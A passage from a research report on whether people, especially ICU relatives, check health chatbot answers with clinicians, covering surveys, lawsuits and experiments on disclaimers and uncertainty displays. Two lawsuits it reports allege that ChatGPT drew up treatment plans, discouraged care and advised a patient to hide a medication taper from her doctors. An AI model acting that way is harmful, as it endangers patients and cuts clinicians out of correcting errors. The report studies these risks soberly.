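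These two results are consistent if people mostly ignored advice they didn't trust, because people have little reason to check an answer they won't act on. But if both figures refer to the same advice, at least 18 of the 63 followed it without cross-checking. Perhaps few of the 12 who did cross-check asked a clinician. Among 132 participants who described how they validated information from the internet in general, 40 (30%) preferred to ask a healthcare professional. The sample of chatbot users is small, and chatbots have become much more common since, so the exact shares are less reliable than the general finding that people checked infrequently.

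In a survey the Harris Poll conducted for Merck Manuals, a medical reference publisher, 90% of people who used AI for medical information said they took steps to check it (*Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools*, 2026).

The question's wording explains much of the gap. The reported question was whether people take steps to check the "legitimacy" of the information. It didn't specify how often, so someone who checked one answer in ten could honestly say yes. Many kinds of check also counted, and people could name more than one. About 41% talked to a healthcare professional, 39% compared the answer with other AI tools or online sources, 37% checked the sources in the AI's own response, and 32% used academic or medical databases. If 90% checked somehow and 41% asked a professional, about half of all users checked only in other ways. Asking a second chatbot is a weak check if it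 was trained on much the same text as the first.

The surveys also sampled people differently. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,057 adults online and found that 62% had used AI for medical information. KFF's March poll took place in almost the same week, included telephone interviews, and found that 32% had used AI for health in the past year. Merck Manuals counted Siri and Google Assistant as AI tools and did not limit its question to the past year, so its 1,285 users probably include many people who would not call themselves chatbot users.

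The sponsor also benefits from the idea that people want something to check AI against. In the same announcement, its editor-in-chief described the company's manuals as a way to make sure that AI results are correct and promoted its own AI search tool. This doesn't make the 90% false. For a caregiver's decision to ask a clinician, though, the 41% is more relevant.

*Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* (Alzghaibi, 2026) surveyed 475 adults in Saudi Arabia with diabetes or high blood pressure. Most of its questions about verification were about using a chatbot to check other information, rather than checking the chatbot's own answers. About 55% of respondents agreed that they used a chatbot to verify what they had read on social media or elsewhere online.

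When these patients wanted to clarify health information of any kind, 58.5% preferred a general search engine such as Google and only 8% preferred a physician they trusted. People with a chronic illness usually have a doctor, so a complete lack of access probably doesn't explain the low figure. However, Alzghaibi recruited them from WhatsApp and Facebook support groups, whose members are more used to looking for answers online than most patients.

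In KFF's June 2026 poll, 36% of people who used social media for health information said they followed up with a doctor "to verify the accuracy of the information" every time or most of the time. Because the question specified that purpose, it measures verification and not just later visits. In its summary, KFF groups social media and AI users together when it says that few of them validate what they find, but it asked only social media users this question, so the 36% can't serve as an estimate for chatbots.

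| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck Manuals | 1,285 US users of AI for medical information | Any step to check the answer | 90% |
| KFF, March | 407 US users of AI for physical health | Seeing a provider afterwards, for any reason | 58% |
| Merck Manuals | The same 1,285 people | Talking to a professional to confirm or clarify | 41% |
| KFF, June | 1,486 US users of social media for health | Following up with a doctor to verify, at least most of the time | 36% |
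| Yun and Bickmore | 63 users of chatbots for health | Cross-checking the information | 19% |
| Alzghaibi | 475 Saudi patients | Preferring a trusted physician for clarification | 8% |

When the June poll asked about confidence in AI, 69% of people who used it for health at least monthly were very or somewhat confident that they could tell true information from false, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Regular users may have learned to spot errors, or people who feel able to spot them may use AI more. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, and it did not test anyone's ability.

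If regular users of health chatbots are no better at recognising false answers than the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, many of them are overconfident. Someone who expects to recognise a false answer will treat one that looks right as safe, and so will put the chance of error close to zero for the errors that are hardest to notice.

### Intentions, reports and observation

Statements about what people would do, such as CareMap participant P15's remark about checking with a doctor, are even weaker evidence. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, participants' intention to seek medical attention was about as strong after high-accuracy answers as after low-accuracy ones, although the low-accuracy answers were the ones that needed checking.

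Intentions and reported behavior can also differ because the questions describe different situations. FindLaw cites a survey in which one in three people said they would skip or delay care if generative AI told them it wasn't necessary. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users reported skipping a visit because of AI. The one in three were responding to a case in which the AI had advised against care, while the 14% is a share of all recent users, many of whom never received such advice. The gap therefore doesn't show that people are more cautious in practice than they expect to be.

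People probably overreport checking because they know it is the responsible thing to do and want to look careful. Alzghaibi warns that participants may have overstated how often they compare online information with authoritative sources. People also forget small checks, such as a quick question to a nurse, which would lower the reported figures, but I would not expect this to cancel out the overreporting.

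None of these surveys involved watching anyone check an answer. In the interview study *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, people thought aloud while looking for health information with tools that included ChatGPT. This method lets a researcher see whether someone opens a source or runs a second search, but a check with a clinician usually happens hours or days after the session. To observe that in an ICU, a researcher would have to follow a relative from the chatbot's answer to the next conversation with the staff.

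### Two lawsuits

Two lawsuits against OpenAI describe in detail how people allegedly came to rely on ChatGPT and didn't get medical care in time. These are the plaintiffs' accounts and are not evidence of how often this happens.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued in California in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for years before he began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that as he shared more of his medical history, ChatGPT gave this advice less often and drew up its own treatment plans.

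By the summer of 2025 he was having dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. The complaint says ChatGPT advised him to stay in a recliner and to treat the problem as serious only after another eight to ten episodes. Relatives urged him to get medical care. On 13 July, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, hours after ChatGPT had allegedly described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". He says his doctors thought his immobility was the likely cause.

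If this account is accurate, nearly every part of the rule went wrong for him. He thought the answers were reliable, so p seemed low, and he did not know how large L was. His experience with doctors had already made another visit seem unpromising. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot convinced him that medical attention might even kill him, which would have made c seem enormous. His family's doubts did not get him to a doctor.

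OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, as Quartz (2026) reported. He pointed to the company's terms of service and said newer versions are better at recognising when a user should seek professional help. His reply describes how people should use ChatGPT but doesn't settle whether GPT-4o's own messages encouraged Winters to use it differently.

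The other suit concerns Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents sued in a California state court in October, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none, and that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

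The suit also alleges that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. A patient who did that could see a doctor regularly and count as having followed up in a survey like KFF's, but the doctor would have no chance to correct the advice, so d in the rule would be close to zero.

A relative of an ICU patient could likewise sit through a family meeting without mentioning what a chatbot told her about the patient's chances. The doctors may then explain the prognosis without knowing which belief to correct.

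## What happens when a family takes the answer to a clinician

In the rule for deciding when to check, d is the chance that a clinician corrects a wrong answer. For that to happen, the relative must reach someone who can answer, mention what she read, ask her question clearly, and get a reply that addresses it. If each step works 80% of the time, and success at one doesn't affect the others, all four work only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

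### Reaching someone and putting the question

Relatives of ICU patients can usually find a nurse more easily than a doctor. A study by Liu and colleagues, though not about intensive care, gives some idea of what happens when people bring chatbot answers to nurses. Between April and July 2025, they interviewed 29 patients and 17 caregivers on several wards of a large general hospital in Jinan, China, and 14 nurses from six hospitals. Twelve of the caregivers had used a chatbot.

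Patients, caregivers and nurses all saw chatbots as a supplement to nurses, and no group saw them as a direct threat to trust between patients and nurses. Patients and caregivers wanted nurses to stay visibly involved. Nurses thought trust depended more on their own competence, which some felt chatbots challenged. One nurse with a year and a half of experience found a chatbot's answers more comprehensive than their own knowledge and worried about being unable to answer patients fully. The patients and caregivers may have been polite about nurses, since ward nurses had introduced them to the researchers and most interviews took place at the bedside.

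Some patients and caregivers wanted nurses to tell them whether the information they had found was correct and how to search better. But one nurse complained of patients who didn't understand a chatbot's answer and asked questions that had little to do with their disease. A relative can make the nurse's job easier by stating the claim and asking whether it applies to the patient. For example, "I read that kidney failure from sepsis is often temporary. Do you expect that for him?" is much easier to answer than "Is ChatGPT right about his kidneys?", though the nurse may still have to pass the question on to a doctor.

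Outside the hospital, reaching a clinician can be the hardest step. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Campos cared for his elderly father, who had a severe itchy rash and a months-long wait for a dermatologist. Campos gave several chatbots his father's records and photos of the rash, compared their answers, and checked the suggestions through web searches and emails to medical professionals. The rash improved a good deal within ten days. One case can't show that the plan caused the improvement, but email let Campos check the suggestions with professionals without waiting months for an appointment.

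### Saying that a chatbot was used

A relative can check a claim with a clinician without saying it came from a chatbot. But a clinician who knows about the chatbot can ask what she typed, notice if she left out something important, such as the patient's dialysis, and correct other answers from the same conversation.

Many people don't tell their doctor that they consulted AI. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 Polish adults recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% said they had not told the doctor, and 11.9% said they had. The survey did not confirm that the visit took place, so some of the 82.5% may never have had the chance to tell a doctor. However, the share was almost the same (82.7%) among people who said AI had never led them to give up a visit.

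Those who answered "no" could give more than one reason. About 88% said they feared a negative reaction from the doctor, and 73% did not want to undermine the doctor's authority. Only 16% cited a lack of time. Some of the people in Jinan had similar fears, and one patient was careful never to tell staff about seeing something online. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) describes a member of an online health community who advised others to weigh AI answers against the doctor's plan but never to confront the doctor with them.

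Doctors also notice that few patients tell them they use AI. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in early 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. About 30% thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so, and 29% said that no patient ever had.

Zocdoc, a company that books medical appointments, commissioned a survey of about 1,000 US patients in February 2026. More than one in five said they had hidden AI use from their doctor, according to KEYT's *The health secret 1 in 5 patients keep from their doctors*. That share is much lower than the Polish figure, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Hiding something is narrower than not mentioning it, and the Polish figure covers only people who had used AI before a visit.

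Telling a doctor about a chatbot's advice only after following it can be as unhelpful as not telling them at all. Rossillo's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'* describes a patient of kidney specialist Heedeok Han who had symptoms of low sodium. ChatGPT recommended stopping one of her medicines. She stopped taking it and told Han only after her sodium had stabilised. The advice seems to have worked, but if it had been dangerous, Han would have had no chance to prevent the harm. He now encourages patients to message him, even though it adds to his work.

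### How clinicians respond

The fear that a doctor will react badly seems exaggerated. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 people who had discussed AI information about symptoms with a doctor how the doctor had reacted. About 58% chose "collaborative", 24% "neutral", 6% "dismissive" and 3% "defensive". The rest said none of these fitted. People probably raise the subject more readily with doctors they expect to be open to it, so a relative who has kept quiet might get a worse reaction than these figures suggest.

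Even when a doctor reacts neutrally, the relative may not learn whether the chatbot was wrong, or why. In the survey's example, the doctor says "I see" and then gives his own assessment.

Doctors' attitudes also depend on what people use the chatbot for. The AMA asked doctors how much they wanted their patients to use AI for different tasks, including several that relatives of ICU patients might try.

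| Task | Definitely or sometimes want it | Rarely or never want it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicines and side effects | 68% | 17% |
| General health questions | 64% | 15% |
| Interpreting laboratory results | 43% | 37% |
| Second opinions on a diagnosis or treatment plan | 37% | 40% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 31% | 46% |
| Interpreting pathology results | 31% | 49% |

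A daughter who asks a clinician what noradrenaline does is likely to get a friendlier response than one who brings a chatbot's reading of her father's brain scan, though the second daughter probably has more need of a check. Physicians interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* made a similar distinction between patients who used AI to learn about their condition and those who treated it as a substitute for clinical judgement.

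Liability may make some doctors reluctant to confirm a chatbot's answer. *Perceptions and Attitudes of Chinese Oncologists Toward Endorsing AI-Driven Chatbots* (2025) reports on telephone interviews with 24 oncologists from four hospitals in late 2024. All had used chatbots, but only seven had ever recommended one to a patient, and 19 were reluctant to use one in clinical practice. Their most common worry was who would be responsible if a patient followed a chatbot's advice and came to harm. One said that patients would assume a tool recommended by a doctor was trustworthy.

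These oncologists were discussing whether to recommend chatbots in general, and the lead researcher recruited them through his or her own professional network. Still, a doctor with the same worry might hesitate to confirm a chatbot's answer in case the family takes that as approval of everything else the chatbot writes. This is another reason for families to ask about the claim itself rather than the chatbot.

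Families may misunderstand even a direct answer. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, 88% of 325 surrogates rated their own understanding as good or excellent, while 76% of 351 physicians rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse. Many of these surrogates were probably overconfident, given how often ICU relatives misunderstand a prognosis, though the physicians may have underestimated them. A surrogate who thinks she has understood won't ask again. Nurses may be able to help. Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*, found that nurses of patients with severe brain injuries seemed to predict accurately which families had understood poorly.

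### Doctors are not the final authority for relatives either

Studies of ICU surrogates from before chatbots existed suggest that relatives often don't accept the right answer from a doctor, at least when the answer is a prognosis. This contradicts an assumption made so far in this report, that a relative who hears the right answer from a doctor will accept it.

Zier, Burack and colleagues (2008), in *Doubt and belief in physicians' ability to prognosticate during critical illness*, interviewed 50 surrogates in the ICUs of three hospitals. Forty-four (88%) expressed doubt about doctors' ability to predict what would happen to critically ill patients. Some believed that God could change the course of the illness, and others believed that nobody can predict the future. Some had known doctors to be wrong before, or doubted them because of predictions made during the current stay. They still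 wanted to hear the prognosis, but most treated it as a rough estimate.

Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *It's not just what the doctor tells me*, asked 179 surrogates in four San Francisco ICUs what they based their view of the patient's prognosis on. Only three (under 2%) relied exclusively on what physicians had told them. Most also considered things like the patient's will to live, earlier recoveries and how the patient looked, and some relied on their own intuition or faith. A few of these are real evidence. For example, a wife may know that her husband recovered from a similar illness two years ago when the doctors did not expect him to.

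White and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, compared the prognostic estimates of 229 surrogates with those of the patients' physicians and found a difference of at least 20 percentage points in 122 cases (53%). The surrogate was more optimistic in about four out of five disagreements, according to Smith, who discussed the study on the medical blog GeriPal. Kiker and colleagues found disagreement for 61% of their 193 patients with brain injuries.

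White and colleagues also looked for the causes of the 122 disagreements:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The surrogate misunderstood the physician's estimate and also believed something different | 65 |
| Misunderstanding only | 38 |
| Different belief only | 7 |
| Missing data | 12 |

Misunderstanding played a part in at least 103 of the 122 cases, and differences in belief in at least 72. Both figures may be somewhat inflated because any gap, however small, counted as a misunderstanding or a difference in belief. Among 71 optimistic surrogates the researchers interviewed, 34 said they needed to keep up hope for the patient's sake, 24 thought the patient had strengths the physician did not know about, and 19 mentioned religious belief.

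The doctors were somewhat better than the surrogates at predicting who would survive. Their AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the surrogates and 0.5 for guessing. So a surrogate has good reason to give the doctor's estimate more weight than her own, but not to treat it as certain.

A caregiver's optimism may affect the patient. In a later ICU study, White and colleagues found that, among patients who died, those whose surrogates had been optimistic stayed in intensive care 56% longer. The optimism may have prolonged treatment, or a slow decline may have given families more reason to hope.

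A chatbot's prognosis is thus one more estimate for a surrogate who already has several. If she accepts a doctor's correction 80% of the time, the 41% from the start of this section falls to 33%. Alemdar and colleagues report that the cancer patients they interviewed trusted the chatbot less when its answers conflicted with their physicians' explanations. But people also use AI to check what doctors tell them. In the Polish survey, about half of the 880 people who had used AI for health had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendations after using it. Gallup found in late 2025 that 56% of recent US users had used AI to do research after seeing a doctor.

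### When the chatbot is right and the clinician is wrong

Sometimes a chatbot's answer helps correct a doctor's mistake. The Star's *The chatbot will see you now* describes the case of Susan Sheridan, the 64-year-old co-founder of a patient safety organisation. When the right side of her face was drooping, she and her husband drove three hours to an emergency room, where a doctor judged her symptoms benign and sent her home. The next day her head hurt badly and she was stumbling over words. She typed "Facial droop, facial pain and dental work" into ChatGPT. One possibility it listed was Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of the muscles on one side of the face that needs prompt treatment to avoid lasting damage. She returned to the emergency room, where a doctor confirmed the diagnosis and gave her steroids and antivirals. She mostly recovered.

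ChatGPT could not examine her face and had only a few words to go on. Its answer was useful even without settling the diagnosis, because it gave her a good enough reason to ask for a second examination. If she had treated the first doctor's opinion as the final check on the chatbot's answer, she would have stayed at home.

In an opposite example from the same article, the family of a patient with seizures that no longer responded to medicine learned about stem cell transplants from a chatbot. The chatbot had not mentioned that the treatment was entirely experimental and that no neurologist would recommend it, so their neurologist, Benjamin Tolchin, had to explain this. To a family, the two situations may have looked much alike, since in both a chatbot suggested something the doctors had not.

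### Two sources that fail for different reasons

A check is more informative when the clinician and the chatbot tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a relative asks a chatbot and a doctor the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets ten wrong. A real doctor would probably do better on questions about this patient. The fewer mistakes the two share, the more of the chatbot's mistakes the check can catch.

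| Shared mistakes | Both wrong | Only the chatbot wrong | Only the doctor wrong | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 of 82 (1%) |
| Half | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 90 (6%) |
| All | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 100 (10%) |

If the doctor and the chatbot share mistakes only by chance, asking the doctor exposes nine of the chatbot's ten errors, and an answer they agree on is almost certainly right. But the doctor exposes none of those errors if the two share all their mistakes, so their agreement doesn't make the answer any more likely to be right.

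The table also shows that a relative can't tell from a disagreement alone who is wrong. In the first row, the chatbot and the doctor disagree 18 times, and each is right in nine of those cases. If the doctor got only two questions wrong instead of ten, he would be right in about 84% of the disagreements. The relative should then usually believe him, but he would still be wrong in about one disagreement in six.

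A chatbot without the patient's record mostly goes wrong because it doesn't know the patient, while a doctor may go wrong because he is rushed or has overlooked something. Checking with the doctor is useful because these causes differ. It is less useful if both work from the same outdated entry in the record, or if the relative gave the chatbot the doctor's own diagnosis. The doctor may also be using AI, and if he looks up the answer with a similar model, he may repeat the chatbot's mistake. In the AMA survey, 39% of physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, and 17% for help with diagnosis.

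Families and clinicians can also make the same mistake. *Differences in Predictions for Survival and Expectations for Goals of Care* (Douglas, Daly and Lipson, 2017) reports a study in which 264 surrogates and 54 physicians predicted whether patients who had been in intensive care for more than three days would survive. Both groups expected fewer deaths than occurred. A hopeful surrogate who checked with one of these physicians could easily have become more confident and still been wrong.

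### What to do about a disagreement

A relative who gets conflicting answers from a chatbot and a doctor should first check that both answer the same question. The chatbot may be describing what usually happens to people with her father's illness, while the doctor is talking about her father in particular. "Survive" might also mean leaving the ICU in one answer and living at home a year later in the other.

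If the conflict is still there, she can ask for the doctor's reasoning without accusing anyone, for example with "What makes his chances worse than usual?" She can then ask which findings the judgement rests on, such as a scan or the way his kidneys have changed over the week, and what would change the doctor's mind. The answers may include something she never told the chatbot, or show that the doctor doesn't know something she does, such as how well her father was managing before he fell ill.

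Asking for the reasoning also helps to separate facts from values. *Burying our mistakes*, an article about prognosis after severe brain injury, argues that doctors' own beliefs about what makes life worth living can affect what they recommend. It also cites research suggesting that doctors tend to be too pessimistic about these patients. The doctors in Douglas and colleagues' study were too optimistic, so a family can't adjust every prognosis in the same direction. The doctor is likely to be the best judge of a prediction such as "He will probably never walk again," but the family may know better than the doctor or the chatbot whether her father would accept such a life.

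A second opinion makes most sense when much depends on the answer and the first doctor's reasons don't explain the conflict. Surrogates in Zier and colleagues' study found a prognosis more believable when several physicians gave similar estimates. But a second doctor who only reads the first one's notes may repeat the same mistake, so it is better if they examine the patient and look at the scans themselves.

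More opinions can also make things harder for a family. *Shared Decision-Making for Patients with Stroke in Neurocritical Care* describes a study of 52 surrogate decision-makers for patients with bleeding in the brain, which found that conflicting prognoses caused the surrogates distress and frustration. If two doctors disagree, a relative can ask them to discuss the case and explain what they still disagree about.

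### Better conversations, or more conflict and work

Supporters of chatbots argue that the tools prepare families to talk to clinicians. A caregiver in Jinan said the family used to simply accept what the doctor said because they understood nothing, but now they could learn something in advance. One of the Chinese oncologists thought that patients who had already dealt with the basic questions could spend the consultation on harder ones. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a Korean psychiatrist was impressed by a patient who summarised conversations with AI and asked for an opinion on them, which seemed a good use of a short appointment.

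Others in the same studies described conflict. A nurse recalled giving a man a very clear explanation after he raised a concern, but he was still only "half convinced". Another oncologist feared that some patients would trust the chatbot more than the doctor. The Korean psychiatrists reported that trust grew when they and the AI agreed, but that disagreement sometimes undermined their authority or the patient's willingness to follow treatment. In *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, 40.5% of 393 physicians agreed that patients' AI tools had a positive influence on the doctor-patient relationship, 29.2% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

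*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that compared patients who had access to a chatbot before a consultation with patients who did not. Physicians found that the patients with access were better prepared and explained themselves more clearly. But those patients rated the communication as worse and were less satisfied with the visit. They were no more likely than the others to miss their appointments.

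The experiment therefore supports both sides, but it doesn't show why the patients were less satisfied. A busy doctor may have seemed curt after a chatbot's long, warm replies, or the patients may have come with expectations the doctor didn't meet.

The evidence on extra work is weaker. HIT Consultant reports that in Zocdoc's survey of about 1,000 healthcare providers, 83% said they had corrected false information that a patient got from AI, and 63% said this took more time during the appointment. Yet 77% felt positive about patients using AI. These are providers' own impressions, and nobody timed the appointments. In the Polish survey, two-thirds of the AI users to whom the question applied said they had asked for extra tests or a second opinion. Such requests create work, but some may have been justified.

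In an ICU, a few extra minutes with one family can mean less time for another. The extra time may still be worthwhile if it corrects a surrogate's mistaken idea of the patient's chances before a decision about life support, but none of these studies measured whether it does. The experiment's finding on preparation doesn't show this either, because a relative who has learned the right terms from a chatbot can seem well prepared to a doctor and still be badly wrong about the prognosis.

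## Warnings, expressions of uncertainty and sources

Caregivers can ask a doctor only a few questions, so it would help if the chatbot showed which of its answers most need checking. Designers have tried general warnings, statements of uncertainty, links to sources, and prompts that make users think before they accept an answer. To help people tell right answers from wrong ones, a feature has to lower their trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. Many experiments measure only overall trust, which can fall without people getting any better at telling the two apart.

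### Disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 models from five companies 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted as a disclaimer any statement that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice.

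| Year of the model's release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash attached a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models averaged about 1%. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers to questions about symptoms, but in only 5.2% for test results and 2.5% for medicines, two topics ICU relatives often ask about.

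However, Sharma and colleagues did not count advice such as "consult your physician", so their figures don't show that models had stopped telling people to see a doctor. They also accessed the models through programming interfaces, not the apps patients use, which can display their own warnings outside the answer.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the line "AI can make mistakes" as the usual warning format in products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of the July launch of Health in ChatGPT also warned that ChatGPT could still be wrong about medical questions. Family caregivers who use the app are unlikely to have read that announcement.

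A warning that appears with every answer can't help a caregiver tell which answers are wrong. Suppose again that a caregiver gets 100 answers, ten of them wrong. If all 100 have a warning, an answer with a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as without the warning. If the chatbot puts warnings on 20 answers at random, two of those 20 will be wrong on average, which is still 10%.

Warnings based on the seriousness of the subject have a similar limitation. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo breast X-rays to interpret, it added a disclaimer to 34% of its answers overall, but to 52% of those about the images most suggestive of cancer. Such a warning may indicate L, the loss from a wrong answer, but not necessarily p, the chance that the answer is wrong.

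A general warning could still lead to a useful check. The daughter in the earlier example thought the chatbot had only a 5% chance of being wrong about her father's prognosis. Asking a clinician was worthwhile above 7%, so she did not ask. A warning that raised her estimate to 8% would have led her to ask. But if it raised her estimates for every answer, she would also ask more unnecessary questions about minor matters.

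Zhou and colleagues tested a much stronger warning on 500 US adults. One group of 116 saw only the standard line below a simulated chat. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations and rated their trust in LLMs for health information.

Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who did not. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, but explaining how LLMs produce errors made no significant further difference. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM (3.85 with cards, 3.97 without). Participants did not have to judge whether answers were right, so the lower trust is not evidence that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.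 Every group saw some warning, so the experiment can't show the effect of the standard line alone.

In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study of 52 people, found that the placement of a disclaimer had no significant effect. Some readers took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which would make them trust the answer more.

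### Saying "I'm not sure"

A statement of uncertainty can help more than a disclaimer if it appears only with doubtful answers, and it can also name the missing information. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scheme for grading medical answers, gives a generic "please consult a doctor" 2 points out of 5. An answer gets 3 if it names the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray. To get 5, it must separate what is established from what is only probable or unresolved, and suggest a next step where relevant.

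For a relative of an ICU patient, "I can't tell whether his kidneys are recovering without today's blood results" is more useful than "consult his doctor", because it gives her something specific to ask a nurse. However, the rubric grades only the answers, not how readers respond to them.

Readers respond to direct statements of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 88% with "I'm sure it's" and 100% with "I know it's". Small differences in wording also mattered. People relied on the answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's".

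The effect was weaker in a September 2023 experiment in which people saw full answers to medical questions. The 404 US participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could look things up. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search system, which answered only half the questions correctly. In two of the groups, half the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, whether or not they were right.

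| Group | Agreed with the AI | Gave a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI sometimes wrote "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI sometimes wrote "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | not applicable | 74.2% |

Only the AI that expressed doubt in the first person made a significant difference compared with one that never expressed doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), which adapted the method for its own experiment, also describes the impersonal wording as less effective. People without AI did at least as well as any group that had it.

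Randomly placed expressions of doubt probably helped because the AI was often wrong and people could find better answers elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own web search for 34% of the answers with an expression of doubt and 23% of the others. An expression of doubt raised the share of correct final answers from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right.

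When a chatbot gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, expressing doubt prevents more mistakes than it causes. But a real chatbot may be right 90 times in 100. If it expressed doubt about every answer and the effects stayed the same size, people would make about 2.7 more mistakes on the 90 right answers and only 0.8 fewer on the ten wrong ones. People might react differently to a more reliable system, but the example shows how doubt about right answers can cause more mistakes than doubt about wrong answers prevents.

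### When uncertainty tracks errors

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models' internal confidence was a better guide to their errors than readers' judgement. Suppose a chatbot gives a caregiver 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and marks the 20 in which it has least confidence as doubtful. If its confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.76, typical of those models, and follows bell curves of equal width for the two groups, it would mark about five of the ten errors. Marking 20 answers at random would catch two on average.

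Steyvers and colleagues also found that readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence. The study tested this directly, but with exam questions and older models.

The method could fail in an ICU in two ways. The model may be confident and wrong, in which case the reader gets no warning. It may also be rightly confident about the general facts but lack information about the patient. Its confidence would not reveal that gap, so the chatbot also needs to state what patient information is missing.

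Villavicencio and colleagues tested numerical uncertainty instead of phrases. Their 192 participants, all US residents with a degree and no medical job, answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which answered four of them correctly. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

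| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 points |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 points |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 points |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 points |

None of the displays increased the difference in the last column, as a display that improved discrimination would. The smaller difference for the single score could be due to chance. Shaded words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, but the accuracy of final answers did not differ significantly between groups. Bold text in Ahmed and colleagues' study also had not helped readers find errors.

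Poor uncertainty scores may explain some of this. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the uncertainty models report is often too low. They also balanced the questions for correctness and level of uncertainty, so the scores may not have helped much in identifying wrong answers. The experiment is therefore a better test of typical uncertainty displays than of displays whose scores closely match the accuracy of the answers.

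People who saw the scores for each step opened links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and also searched the web less often. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. But they searched the web more often when the answer was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), while the group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference. Focusing checks on wrong answers would be valuable to a relative who has time to check only a few, though here it did not lead to more correct final answers.

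### Explanations and sources

Explanations are meant to help readers see whether an answer makes sense, and sources are meant to let them check it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both with 308 US adults. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Each chatbot answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

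| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
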